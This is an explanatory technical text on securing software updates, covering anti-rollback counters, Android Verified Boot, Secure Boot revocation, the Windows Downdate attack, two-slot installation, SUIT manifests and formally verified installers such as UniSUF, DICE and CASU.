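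UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, sets requirements for vehicle software updates but does not prescribe Uptane or any other design. In countries that apply it, a carmaker needs a certified system for managing software updates before a new type of vehicle can be approved. The carmaker must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates, and if an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to restore its previous software or reach a safe state.

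Carmakers can build their own Uptane system or buy one. The deployment guide names HERE Technologies and Airbiquity as commercial suppliers and lists several open-source projects, such as aktualizr, that implement all or part of the Standard. Lorch and colleagues list Infiniti, Renault, Bosch and Continental among Airbiquity's major clients.

They also reported in 2024 that developers were integrating Uptane into Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that Toyota, Honda, Ford, Nissan, Mercedes and Audi use, but found that the implementation left out core parts of the Standard, including some of the metadata checks. A car whose software is said to support Uptane may therefore lack some of these protections.

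## Blocking old signed software with anti-rollback counters

A version check needs a record of earlier versions. The TUF client in the worked example rejected timestamp 55 because its disk held timestamp 57. An attacker who can rewrite that disk can restore its contents from a month ago, including the old program, its genuine signature and the client's old records. The checks then pass because the old files are no older than the restored records. Malware with administrator rights, a thief who has the device, or an employee of the company hosting a rented server can do this.

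Encryption and stored hashes do not prevent rollback, because the attacker can restore the old encrypted data and its hash together. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that allows ten guesses at a password and keeps the count in a file. The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which uses hardware to protect a program's memory even from the machine's operator, but does not protect the disk. An attacker can get unlimited guesses by repeatedly making some guesses, crashing the machine, restoring the disk to its state before the guesses and restarting the program. While the program is running, it can detect changes to the file by keeping a hash of it in protected memory. The crash clears that memory, so after a restart the program cannot tell a restored disk from the disk it left behind.

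An anti-rollback counter is a number in tamper-resistant storage that can only increase, so an attacker who restores an old disk image cannot reset the counter to its old value. The publisher signs each software image together with a number, and the device runs the image only if that number is at least as high as the counter. The counter blocks only images with lower numbers. An attacker who withholds new releases keeps the counter from increasing, so the device still needs expiry dates to detect such a freeze attack.

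### Fuses, protected flash and security chips

Designers usually keep the counter in one of three places. The first is a row of one-time fuses, which are links on the processor chip that firmware can burn but nobody can restore. The counter's value is the number of burnt fuses, so each increase uses up at least one. If a chip has 32 of these fuses and the manufacturer supports the device for ten years, the manufacturer can raise the counter about three times a year.

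The replay-protected memory block (RPMB) is a small area of a flash storage chip. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard eMMC and UFS chips, which are common in phones and many vehicles, include an RPMB. The storage chip shares a secret key with the protected part of the processor. Each write includes a code computed from the key, the data and the number of writes so far, so an attacker cannot replay an old write. Each read request includes a random number that the chip returns with its answer, so an attacker cannot replay an old answer either.

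A trusted platform module (TPM), a security component in most recent PCs, can keep counters that cannot be lowered. Its memory is slow and wears out with repeated writing, so it suits a counter that rises a few times a year but not one that must rise every time a program saves data. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that early versions of Intel's SGX included their own counters, but most recent trusted execution environments, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV, do not. Programs in these environments that need such a counter must use a TPM, a separate hardware security module or a counter service on the network.

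| | One-time fuses | RPMB | TPM counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A fixed number of increases, often a few dozen | At least 128 kilobytes, enough for many counters | 64-bit numbers, but room for only a few counters |
| Wear | None, but each increase uses up fuses | Flash wear, and a limit of about 4.3 billion writes | Flash wear, so unsuitable for frequent increases |
| Cost | Space on the processor chip | No extra part if the device has eMMC or UFS storage, but someone must install the key | None in most PCs, an extra part in many small devices |
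| Who can raise it | Code that the chip allows to burn fuses, usually early in startup | Whoever holds the key, usually trusted software in the protected part of the processor | Software that meets the access rule set for the counter |
| Who can lower it | Nobody | Whoever holds the key | Nobody |

RPMB guarantees only that a value is the one the key holder last wrote, and the key holder can write a lower number. The trusted software must therefore prevent a counter in RPMB from decreasing, and a flaw in that software could let an attacker lower it.

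An attacker who can raise a fuse counter can burn all the fuses, leaving a device that rejects every genuine image. This is a fast-forward attack from which the device cannot recover. Designers should therefore let only the earliest startup code raise the counter, and only to a number read from an image with a valid signature.

### The rule in Android Verified Boot

Google's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* documents the version check that Android devices perform when they start. A small read-only program verifies the next program before running it, and so on up to the operating system. The bootloader, which starts the operating system, reads a signed structure that contains hashes of the system's parts and a number called the rollback index. The rule has four steps:

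1. The publisher raises the rollback index in its images as it fixes security flaws.
2. The device keeps a *stored rollback index* in storage where it can detect tampering by the operating system. If it detects any, reading the index fails with an error.
3. At each start, the bootloader verifies the image's signature and compares the two numbers. It rejects the image if the image's index is lower than the stored index.
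4. The bootloader raises the stored index to match the image's index, but only after the new system has started successfully.

When different organisations sign different parts of the system, a device can have a separate index for each part. The image must then pass the comparison for every index.

The fourth step matters on devices with two slots, A and B, each holding a complete system. The updater writes the new system to the idle slot, so the device can return to the old one if the new one fails. (The next section covers this method.) Once the new system works, the device marks its slot as successful, and the bootloader can raise the stored index the next time it starts that slot.

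Suppose the stored index is 4.

| Index in the image | What the bootloader does | Stored index afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rejects the image, because 3 is lower than 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Starts the image | 4 |
| 5 | Starts the image | 4 at first, then 5 after a successful start and one more restart |

Slot A holds image 4, and the updater writes image 5 to slot B. If image 5 crashes during startup, the device returns to slot A, which can still boot because the stored index is 4. If image 5 starts, the device marks slot B as successful and raises the stored index to 5 at the next restart. From then on, the bootloader rejects image 4, including the copy in slot A. Until that restart, an attacker can still bring back image 4, so phones that rarely restart stay exposed longer.

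If the bootloader raised the stored index to 5 before trying image 5, and image 5 crashed, the device would have nothing to run because the bootloader would reject image 4. If the bootloader never raised the stored index, an attacker could install image 4 even years later and exploit any flaw that image 5 fixed. The same is true if the publisher forgets to raise the index in its images. Google's build system sets the index to 0 unless the manufacturer specifies another value, and if every image has index 0, every old image passes the rollback check.

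Some operating systems let users return to an earlier version. For these, Google suggests setting the stored index to the highest value that still lets every working slot start. With images 4 and 5 installed, that value is 4. The bootloader then has to verify both slots at every start, which may slow startup. An attacker can also still exploit the flaws in image 4 until the next update overwrites it.

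Owners can also turn the check off by *unlocking* the device, which lets them run their own software. The device must require someone to confirm this in person, and it must erase the user's data and reset all stored indexes to zero. Burnt fuses cannot be reset, so this design needs rewritable storage. *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, part of the documentation for the widely used bootloader U-Boot, describes an option to store the indexes and the lock state in RPMB. A device's bootloader often has its own counter, which may still be enforced when the device is unlocked.

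### When to raise the counter

Raising the counter blocks old versions with known flaws, but it also blocks the version a user would return to if the new one proved faulty. Waiting for one successful start before raising the counter protects only against faults that appear at startup. A release may start normally and then drain the battery, lose data or break an application.

Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* reported on 19 January 2026 that recent builds of ColorOS, OnePlus's software for China, had added hardware anti-rollback protection. According to a community warning reproduced by 9to5Google, the update burned a fuse on the OnePlus 13, 13T and 15. Installing any earlier version, or a custom system built before the change, would then make the phone unusable, and the unofficial repair tools would no longer work.

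OnePlus replied eight days later. According to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026), the company confirmed that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades from builds numbered 16.0.2.50x to strengthen security, and that this also applied to OxygenOS, its software for other countries. It promised to restore downgrades in its next routine update. Owners whose phones had stopped working had to contact customer support. The reports of dead phones came from users, and the fuse explanation came from the community. If the phones did burn fuses, no update can reverse that, and OnePlus could restore downgrades only by reissuing the older releases with a higher anti-rollback number.

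In 2022, Android 13 fixed flaws in the bootloader of the Pixel 6 and 6 Pro and raised the bootloader's counter, so the phones could no longer run existing versions of Android 12. Developers still needed Android 12 to test their applications. Google's *Developer Support images for Pixel* offers them versions of Android 12 with the repaired bootloader and the higher counter value. A phone can move between these images and the latest release, but not back to the original Android 12. The counter covers only the bootloader. The rest of the system in these images has the security fixes of February or July 2022 and receives no automatic security updates, so Google advises against using them for general purposes.

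A publisher can prepare such an image before raising the counter by adding the security fix to the previous release and giving it the new number. Users can then return to a version without the known flaw, but the publisher has to build and test two releases instead of one.

Another option is to ship the fix first and raise the counter a few weeks later, once user reports suggest that the release is sound. Until then, an attacker who controls a device's storage can return it to the flawed version. For a phone, that usually requires having it in hand or having already broken into it, so a short delay may add little risk. If the suspected attacker is the operator of a rented server, they already control its storage, so the counter should be raised at once.

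Having two system slots does not remove the problem either. 9to5Google's *Pixel 10's May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026) reproduces Google's warning for four Pixel 10 models, whose May 2026 update raised the bootloader's counter. After a phone has started the new system successfully, its idle slot still contains the older bootloader. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* explains that if the owner then installs a build that fails to start in the active slot, the phone tries the idle slot, rejects the older bootloader there and cannot start at all. Google gave the same warning for a May 2025 update to other Pixel models.

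In this case, the phone had started successfully, as Android's rule requires, and it still lost its fallback. Google tells people who install builds by hand to install the complete update a second time, so that both slots hold a system that can start. An updater could refresh the second slot itself before it raises the counter. This would take extra time and writes to flash, but raising the counter would not leave the device with only one usable system.

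### Generation numbers and forbidden hashes

Phones usually have one manufacturer that decides when to raise the number, but PCs run startup programs from many publishers, each with its own version numbers. UEFI Secure Boot, the check in a PC's firmware, runs a startup program only if a trusted key signed it. Microsoft signs its own boot manager and also signs shim, a small program that most Linux distributions use to start their bootloaders.

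The original way to block an old program was to add its hash to dbx, a list in the firmware. Every build has a different hash, so a flaw in a widely used program requires many entries. In 2020, blocking the BootHole flaw in GRUB, the bootloader of most Linux distributions, took about 150 hashes and three certificates. At 48 bytes each, the hashes took up about 7 kilobytes. The whole revocation used around 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a typical PC has for the list, so two more of that size would have nearly filled it.

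Shim's developers responded with SBAT (Secure Boot Advanced Targeting), which blocks programs by generation number. Each startup program contains a table, covered by the program's signature, that lists its components and their generations. The PC stores the lowest acceptable generation of each component in a firmware variable that only code running before the operating system can change. Suppose a flaw affects every build of GRUB up to generation 3, and the developers label the fixed version generation 4. A single entry in that variable, `grub,4`, then makes shim reject every older build from every distribution. A distribution that introduced a flaw of its own can raise a separate number that applies only to its builds.

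| | Forbidden hashes (dbx) | Generation numbers (SBAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Space for one flaw | One entry for every affected build | One entry for each component |
| Builds nobody has listed | Still run | Blocked if their generation is too low |
| Blocking a single bad build | Possible | Also blocks everything older |
| Program that checks | The firmware | Shim, so copies of shim without SBAT need a hash entry |

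A designer therefore needs both generation numbers and hashes. Generation numbers handle the common case, in which a flaw affects everything before a certain release. Hashes handle malicious programs signed by mistake and programs too old to contain a generation number.

Either method can stop a working machine from starting. In August 2024, a Windows update raised the SBAT minimum on some PCs that also had Linux installed, and their older copies of shim or GRUB would no longer start. Microsoft had meant to exclude these PCs, but its check for a second operating system missed some of them.

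Each manufacturer's firmware also handles changes to its own list differently. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* describes several exceptions. Microsoft holds the change back on some Arm-based PCs until it detects repaired firmware. Macs with Apple's T2 security chip accept changes to the list only through macOS updates, so attempts from within Windows fail.

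### Windows Downdate

Startup checks protect only the files they cover. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Alon Leviev of the security company SafeBreach presented Windows Downdate, a tool that took over the Windows update process to install old files. SecurityWeek's *Windows Update Flaws Allow Undetectable Downgrade Attacks* reported that the PC could then falsely appear fully up to date.

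According to SecurityWeek's *More Details Shared on Windows Downgrade Attacks After Microsoft Rolls Out Mitigations*, the tool could return shared program libraries, drivers and the kernel (the core of the operating system) to earlier versions. Leviev also defeated virtualization-based security (VBS), which isolates secrets and security checks from the rest of Windows to protect them even if an attacker controls the kernel. Windows started without VBS when one of its files failed verification, unless an administrator had marked VBS as mandatory. Few administrators had done this, because Microsoft did not document the setting until September 2024.

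The signatures did not prevent the attack because the old files were genuine Microsoft files, and Windows set no minimum version for them at the time. Leviev described the attack as working on any Windows machine, but an attacker generally needed administrator rights first. Someone with those rights can already do great damage, so the attack mattered most for protections, such as VBS, that are meant to withstand an administrator.

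Microsoft treated the findings as two vulnerabilities. The first was in the update process. According to GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability record, a user with only basic rights could exploit it if a privileged user took a further action, and the fix dates to 8 October 2024. The second let an administrator replace current VBS files with old ones. It took longer to fix because, Microsoft explained, the company had to block a very large number of files and test the result carefully. Microsoft chose to block them by file version instead of listing each one, much as SBAT uses generation numbers.

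Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024, last revised December 2025) describes two levels of protection. In the first, on by default since 2025, a signed policy loads each time the PC starts and blocks outdated VBS files until the PC shuts down. Users can still uninstall an update.

Administrators can add a second policy that also persists across restarts. Windows records it in a firmware variable, and if someone removes the policy or restores an older one, the PC does not start and shows no error message. Reformatting the disk does not fix this. The owner has to turn off Secure Boot in the firmware settings before removing the policy. Recovery disks and network boot servers also need the latest updates, or they may not work with the PC.

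On Windows 11 version 24H2 and two server versions, Microsoft ties the encryption keys for virtualization-based security (VBS) data to the default policy, using a processor feature that measures the system as it starts. If an attacker restores both the old files and the old policy, the machine may start, but it cannot decrypt the VBS data. Users can go back one update without losing access to that data, unless the optional policy is in place.

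An ordinary PC has some protection by default, but complete protection across restarts is still optional and can leave the machine unable to start. The guidance covers only VBS files, not the other drivers and libraries that the tool could replace. Organisations can also check their PCs remotely. The TPM protects a log of the policy version that each PC loaded, and Microsoft's verification service can refuse to certify a PC that loaded an older version.

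### Rolling back stored data

Counters that set a minimum version do not protect a program's data, such as the password program's record of guesses, because data can change many times a second without a new software release. For data, the counter must identify the latest saved state exactly. Burke and colleagues describe the usual method. The system hashes every object, combines the hashes into one, attaches the current counter value and signs the result to make a *seal*. Each save raises the counter and produces a new seal. When the program reads its data, it checks the signature, the hashes and whether the seal's number equals the counter. An old copy has an old number, so the program rejects it.

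A trusted execution environment (TEE) typically encrypts its data with a key tied to one processor and one exact version of the program, so an updated program cannot read what the previous version saved. Wilde and colleagues built Keyfort, an extension for TEEs on RISC-V processors that transfers the data to the new version and then rejects every earlier version. If any part of the update fails, the old program continues. In their tests, updating a program with up to 16 kilobytes of data interrupted it for 10 milliseconds.

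Chu and colleagues distinguish *rollback detection*, in which a program detects the attack but may have to stop, from *rollback resistance*, in which it recovers the current data and continues. With detection alone, an attacker can still use a rollback to shut the program down. Their system, Rollbaccine, provides resistance by copying disk writes to other machines. After a crash, it restores any missing data from those copies, as long as at least one machine still has the data.

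Waiting for another machine to confirm every write would be very slow, so Rollbaccine waits for confirmation only of the writes that programs already mark as needing to survive a crash. It copies the others in the background. Because it works below the file system, programs need no changes. Chu and colleagues also proved that a disk restored this way is always in a state that an ordinary crash could have left.

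They tested Rollbaccine with the database PostgreSQL, the distributed storage system HDFS and two Linux file systems. In most tests, throughput and delay worsened by at most 19%. On a simulated mail server that constantly forces data to disk, however, throughput fell by 71% and delay rose to 2.7 times the normal figure. On workloads with many writes, Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as Nimble, an earlier system that requires developers to adapt their programs. Rollbaccine protects only data that a program forces to disk. If the password program did not force its count to disk, an attacker could crash the machine before the write and guess again, without restoring old data.

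Neither method allows an owner to go back to an earlier version on purpose. Administrators regularly do this when a new release crashes or someone has entered a wrong setting, but the counter blocks it as if it were an attack. Letting an ordinary tool choose the earlier release creates another opening for attackers. Suppose an administrator wants to leave a faulty release 9 and consults a list of earlier releases on storage that an attacker controls. The attacker supplies an old copy of the list with its genuine old seal. That copy still includes release 5, which the organisation has since withdrawn because of a flaw, and the administrator installs that release.

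REBOUND, a system by Burke and colleagues, prevents this by including the history and the rules about permitted releases in the newest seal. A trusted program checks every change. To go back, an administrator names the earlier release, and the program checks whether the rules allow it and records who asked and why in a log that reveals tampering. Going back creates a new state with a new seal, much as Google gave Android 12 a higher number. Withdrawing a release removes it from the permitted choices, and an attacker cannot restore it by supplying an old list.

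Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on software releases in GitLab CI, a service that builds and deploys programs automatically. It added less than a second to simple builds and under 5% to the time of complex ones, which can take minutes or hours. After 100 releases, an update or rollback took between half a second and one second per object, and querying the log took less than 13 milliseconds. These times suit software releases, which happen a few times a day, better than a database that saves data continuously. Developers have to change their programs slightly to call REBOUND. The log matters most when an attacker gets in through the administrator's account, because the rules may permit a harmful rollback and only the log would show who ordered it.

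## Installing an update safely and proving the installer correct

An anti-rollback counter stops a device from running old software, but something still has to install the new software. The specification for The Update Framework (TUF) excludes "performing the actual update of application files" from its goals. The TUF client's role ends once it has checked a downloaded file and copied it to a location that the updater chooses. The power may then fail while the updater is replacing the old program, the new program may crash at startup, or an attacker may alter the file after the client has checked it.

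### Two-slot installation

The simplest installer writes the new program over the old one. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2022), in *CASU*, considered this method for small microcontrollers. If the device resets while copying the new program from RAM into flash, it loses the RAM copy and is left with a half-overwritten old program. They prefer to store the new program in a separate part of flash, check it there, and then change a pointer that tells the device which program to run. This takes twice the space, which they consider acceptable because their target devices have at least 8 KB of flash and programs are usually under 2 KB. The survey *Remote Attestation* (2021) describes some devices that instead collect the whole update in an external flash chip before copying it across. Such a device must be able to restart the copying after an interruption.

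Larger devices often have two slots, each with room for a complete system. Suppose the device is running version 4 from slot A and the updater has to install version 5.

1. The updater marks slot B as unusable and writes version 5 there, while version 4 keeps running.
2. It reads slot B back and checks the hash and signature of what the flash now contains.
3. It writes a boot record that tells the bootloader to try slot B up to three times.
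4. The device restarts. The bootloader reduces the number of remaining tries, verifies slot B and starts it.
5. Version 5 runs health checks.
6. If they pass, the updater marks slot B as successful, which commits the update. If they fail, or the tries run out, the bootloader returns to slot A.

Only after the sixth step should the device raise its anti-rollback counter.

| Power fails during | After the restart |
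|---|---|
| Writing (1) | Version 4 runs, and the updater writes slot B again |
| Checking (2) | Version 4 runs, and the updater repeats the check |
| Writing the boot record (3) | Version 4 runs if the new record is incomplete, otherwise the bootloader tries version 5 |
| The trial start or health checks (4, 5) | The bootloader tries version 5 again, or returns to version 4 if no tries remain |
| The commit (6) | Version 5 stays if the record is complete, otherwise the bootloader treats it as another trial |

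The third and sixth steps are safe only if a power cut cannot destroy the boot record. A common method is to keep two copies, each with a sequence number and a checksum, and always overwrite the older one. The bootloader then uses the newest complete copy.

In the fourth step, the bootloader has to reduce the number of remaining tries before it starts the new system. If it did so afterwards, a version that crashed at startup would never use up its tries, and the device would restart forever. A system can also hang without crashing, so devices use a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the machine unless the software keeps resetting it.

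Health checks should cover whatever the owner would need to repair the device remotely, especially the updater. But if a check requires an answer from the update server, an attacker who blocks the connection can make every new version fail and keep the device on version 4, which may have a known flaw. Having the updater verify signed test metadata stored on the device is safer, but would miss a broken network driver. The device can also test its connection, but it should retry for some time before giving up.

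A new version may convert the user's data to a format that the old version cannot read. The updater should postpone the conversion until after the commit or keep a copy of the old data.

Some devices restrict which software can change the boot record. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes how, on the open-source security chip OpenTitan, the owner's software can only send requests to an early boot stage to switch slots or raise the minimum version. Flaws in the owner's much larger software therefore cannot corrupt the record directly, although an attacker who controls that software may still be able to send requests.

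### Between the check and the use

A successful check shows only what the bytes were when the checker read them. If a bootloader verifies a program in an external flash chip and then reads it again to run it, an attacker with a device on the chip's wires can supply the genuine program for the first reading and malware for the second. The same attack works on an ordinary computer if an updater verifies a file in a shared folder and another program replaces it before the installer opens it. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

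One defence is to copy the program into memory that the attacker cannot change, then check and run that copy. DICE, an industry standard for starting small devices securely, works this way. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) present a formally verified implementation of it in *DICE*. They stress that the first boot stage must jump to the copy in RAM that it has just authenticated.

Another defence is to lock the program's memory. *FAARM* (2025) proposes this for the firmware of Arm's Mali graphics processors. A routine at the processor's most privileged level hashes the firmware, checks its signature and version, writes it to protected memory and locks it. The published listing reads the firmware once to hash it and again to copy it, so it is safe only if nobody can change the original between the two reads. The routine also requires the version to be higher than the last one accepted. Read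 literally, this would stop a device from reloading its current firmware, so an implementation should accept an equal version, as Android does.

A check during installation does not detect later changes. Verified boot repeats the check at each start, but malware can still alter a program in memory between restarts. In remote attestation, a device reports a hash of its current software when its owner asks, but malware may arrive after one report and erase itself before the next.

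### SUIT: a signed list of installation steps

The SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published its architecture in 2021 as RFC 9019. It separates the author of the firmware, the server that stores it, the device that installs it, and a tracker that records which devices need updates. The author signs a small file called a manifest, which contains the firmware's hash and the steps for installing it. The device trusts the author's key, so the files can pass through an untrusted server, a home gateway or a USB stick.

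A SUIT manifest contains the installation steps as short commands, whereas most update formats describe a file and leave the steps to code on the device. Commands called *conditions* check things such as whether the device is the right model or whether a stored image matches its hash. Commands called *directives* perform actions such as fetching, copying or starting an image. The device stops if a condition fails, unless the manifest provides an alternative.

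A manifest for a device with two slots might work like this:

1. Check the manufacturer and model.
2. Find out which slot is free, and choose the image built for it. Small devices often run programs directly from flash, so an image built for slot A may not run in slot B.
3. Fetch that image into the free slot and compare its hash with the one in the manifest.
4. At each later start, check the hash again, then run the image.

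The fourth step applies the author's instructions to startup as well as installation. Each manifest also carries a sequence number, and the device rejects any manifest with a lower number than the one it already has. It needs to keep this number in protected storage, as it would an anti-rollback counter.

The IETF published a companion document, RFC 9124, in 2022, which lists the information a manifest needs and the threats each item addresses. Both documents are informational, so neither is a binding standard. The working group intends the manifest format to become a standard, but it was still a draft in mid-2025. Products that use the format should state which draft they follow, because the commands and their encoding can differ between drafts.

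A SUIT manifest has no equivalent of TUF's short-lived timestamp file, so a device that relies on the manifest alone may not notice that someone is hiding a newer one. TUF can deliver any type of file, so a publisher could deliver SUIT manifests through a TUF repository and get the protections of both.

### What a verified installer is

A verified installer has a computer-checked mathematical proof that it always does what a written specification requires. The proof covers every input the specification allows, while tests try only selected inputs. But each proof applies to only one part of the update system. A protocol proof is about the messages that servers and devices exchange, and a code proof is about the program that reads those messages and checks signatures. A proof about hardware and software together is about what a processor allows its programs to do.

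### A protocol proof: UniSUF

UniSUF (Unified Software Update Framework) is a design for updating vehicle software, developed by researchers at Volvo Cars, Chalmers University of Technology and elsewhere. Unlike Uptane, it specifies how to install updates as well as how to deliver them.

The car first sends the carmaker a signed list of its software. The carmaker's servers then build a package for that one car, containing download instructions, installation instructions and encrypted keys. The software is stored separately. Each file is signed by its supplier, then encrypted, then signed by the carmaker. In the car, a trusted execution environment decrypts the keys. The car then goes offline, unlocks its ECUs and sends them the software.

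Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*, modelled this process in ProVerif, a tool that treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable and looks for any sequence of attacker actions that violates a stated rule, however many updates run at once. The researchers set six requirements and proved two of them by hand.

| Requirement | Method |
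|---|---|
| The attacker never learns the keys or the software | ProVerif |
| Keys, instructions and software come unchanged from their rightful source | ProVerif |
| Material from one update cannot be reused in another | ProVerif |
| The steps happen in the specified order | ProVerif |
| Each item is processed only once in each update | By hand |
| Every update ends, whether it succeeds or fails | By hand |

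Rules about order take the form "if C has happened, then B happened before it, and A before that". Such a rule holds trivially in a model where C never happens, so the researchers also used ProVerif to confirm that C can happen.

The researchers divided the process into 14 parts, which ProVerif checked in about two seconds in total on a laptop. Writing such a model takes much longer, but the proof is done during design, so it does not slow the car's updates. The researchers argued without ProVerif that the 14 results together cover the whole process.

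The result holds only under restrictive assumptions. The attacker can read and change messages on only one link, and the model treats all the others as secure. The model includes one supplier, one repository and one ECU per car, and no component or key is ever compromised. In Lorch and colleagues' 2024 analysis of Uptane, by contrast, the attacker had stolen keys and control of the car's internal network.

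The two hand proofs follow almost directly from their assumptions. Each item is processed once because every participant keeps a permanent log of its messages and ignores repeats. An attacker who could restore a car's old storage could erase recent entries from that log. Every update ends because each participant stops at the expiry time, but the proof does not require the car to work afterwards. If a brake update needs a matching stability-control update, the two ECUs could still end up incompatible, and a model with one ECU cannot show this. Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not make a real implementation secure.

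### A code proof: DICE

In the DICE standard, each device has a secret number that only the first boot stage can read. That stage loads the next piece of firmware, authenticates it, and uses the secret to compute a value from its hash:

CDI = HMAC(device secret, hash of the firmware)

HMAC combines a key with a message to produce a result that nobody can predict without the key. The first stage then disables access to the secret until the next reset and passes the CDI to the firmware. The firmware derives the device's identity key from the CDI, and a further key from the CDI and the hash of the next layer.

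Changing any layer changes the keys that depend on it. If an attacker installs an old firmware version with a genuine signature, the device can start, but it cannot produce the current version's keys. A server that checks for the expected keys can then reject the device.

A mistake in this code is hard to repair. The first stage may be in permanent memory, and replacing the second changes the device's identity and invalidates the manufacturer's certificate, so the manufacturer might have to recall the device. Tao and colleagues therefore wrote both stages in Low*, a language in which programmers write code and proofs together and which a compiler translates into C. They proved four properties:

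- **Confidentiality.** The secret does not leak into any output.
- **Correctness.** The code derives keys and certificates as the specification requires.
- **Memory safety.** The code never reads or writes outside its proper memory, so there are no buffer overflows.
- **Resistance to timing attacks.** The sequence of instructions and memory addresses does not depend on the secrets.

Certificates have a complicated format, and mistakes in the code that handles them have caused many vulnerabilities. Tao and colleagues wrote and verified a library that produces the certificates DICE needs, and used an existing verified library for the cryptography. In tests on a commercial microcontroller, replacing an unverified handwritten version with the verified code had little or no effect on program size or startup time.

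The proof assumes an attacker who can tamper with the device's flash memory and external connections but cannot make the processor malfunction. It also relies on the manufacturer's hardware-specific code, such as the function that disables access to the secret. It covers starting software but not installing it, so something else has to write the new firmware to flash.

### A proof about hardware and software: CASU

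CASU, the system by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, does install updates. It targets microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory, which have no hardware for separating trusted programs from others. A small circuit beside the processor monitors its signals and resets the device if either of two rules is broken:

1. Only the trusted code in permanent memory may change the installed program or the pointer to it.
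2. Only the installed program and that trusted code may run.

Malware that gets into RAM cannot run, and a flaw in the program cannot let an attacker rewrite it.

To send an update, the owner's server computes an HMAC over the new program, its version number and a random number, using a key it shares with the device. The old program stores the update in a free part of flash and calls the trusted code, which checks that the version has increased and that the HMAC matches. The trusted code then sets a flag, changes the pointer, replaces the table of interrupt handlers, computes a receipt with the same key, and clears the flag. Any attempt to interrupt this sequence resets the device, so the update can't be changed between being checked and being used.

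If the power fails before the flag is set, the old program runs and the server has to send the update again. If it fails while the flag is set, the trusted code runs first at the next boot and restarts the installation. If the power fails after the installation but before the new program has sent the receipt, the server cannot confirm that the update succeeded. It sends the same program again with a higher version number, and the device reinstalls it in under a second.

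The researchers automatically translated the circuit's design into the input language of the model checker NuSMV, which verified 12 properties in 0.9 seconds using 148 MB of memory. Ten of the properties came from VRASED, an earlier verified design on which CASU builds. The circuit added 99 logic elements (5.3%) and 34 registers (4.9%) to the unmodified processor. The lower overheads the researchers quote, 3% and 0.3%, are relative to VRASED. CASU reserves 41 bytes of memory. Checking and installing a 734-byte program took about 0.2 seconds.

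PURE, an earlier design for similar devices, lets a device prove to its owner that it has carried out an update, a reset or an erasure. It needs more hardware than CASU and does not stop malware from changing the program afterwards.

The proof covers the circuit. A proof is also reported for the cryptographic library, but not for the roughly 140 lines of C that use it to check and install an update. The first rule allows that code to change anything, so a mistake in its version check would not violate either proven rule. A reviewer can read 140 lines in full. For comparison, Keyfort, the system by Wilde and colleagues that updates programs in trusted execution environments, adds about 540 lines for updates and for moving programs between devices.

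CASU also has no trial start. Keeping two programs in flash protects it against power failure, but once the pointer changes, the device no longer accepts the old program, so the new one has to receive the next update. If a genuine update breaks the download routine, the owner may have to reprogram the device by hand.

### What the proofs leave out

RIOT is an operating system for small devices, and its bootloader starts the newest valid program in flash. In *Verified functional programming of an IoT operating system's bootloader*, Yuan and Talpin proved in about a month that their version is memory-safe and meets its specification. They also modelled the processor instructions that jump to the chosen program. But the specification accepts any program whose header has the right checksum, and anyone can compute a checksum. An attacker who can write to flash can add malware with a very high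 version number, and the verified bootloader will choose it, as specified. Because the checksum covers only the header, the bootloader could also choose a half-written program unless the updater writes the header last. It also doesn't limit the number of tries, so it would restart a crashing program indefinitely.

Tao and colleagues must trust the proof checker, the translator that produces C, and the C compiler, unless they use a compiler that has itself been proved correct. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes verified firmware for a Ledger device, which signs cryptocurrency transactions. Its trusted parts include the proof assistant's core, a chain of compilers, the program that runs the compiled code, and the functions that operate the device. The correctness of the main compiler is still a conjecture, and the application is a toy that implements no real cryptocurrency protocol.

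Code proofs assume that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an attacker who replaces a device's firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage during the signature check, which can make the check wrongly succeed on an unprotected device. Both the DICE and CASU proofs exclude such attacks. Manufacturers can add voltage sensors or repeat the check, but a proof about the program does not show whether these measures work.

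None of these proofs shows that a signed program is safe to run. If an intruder gets malware signed, as happened at Red Hat in 2008, a correct installer will install it, and CASU would then protect it from changes until the next update. A later section covers proofs about what an update contains.

### Parts of the path without a verified implementation

No published proof appears to cover the whole update process, from the repository to a committed installation. Hagen and colleagues describe the closest work on the client. Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) ran an Uptane client inside a trusted execution environment on a Raspberry Pi and verified some security properties of its code. They assumed the environment and the server were trustworthy, but Uptane's threat model includes attackers compromising some servers. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) applies verified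 parsing to CBOR and COSE, the data and signature formats that SUIT manifests use.

| Part of the path | Closest verified work | Apparently still unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Checking update metadata | Some properties of an Uptane client | A complete TUF or Uptane client |
| Reading and following a manifest | Parsers for CBOR and COSE | A program that carries out SUIT's commands |
| Writing the new program | CASU's monitoring circuit | The code that checks and installs the update |
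| Choosing a slot | RIOT's bootloader | Signature checks and limited tries |
| Health checks, commit and return | None | The whole step |
| Raising the anti-rollback counter | None | The whole step |
| Updating several ECUs together | UniSUF's protocol, with one ECU | Agreement among ECUs to commit or return |

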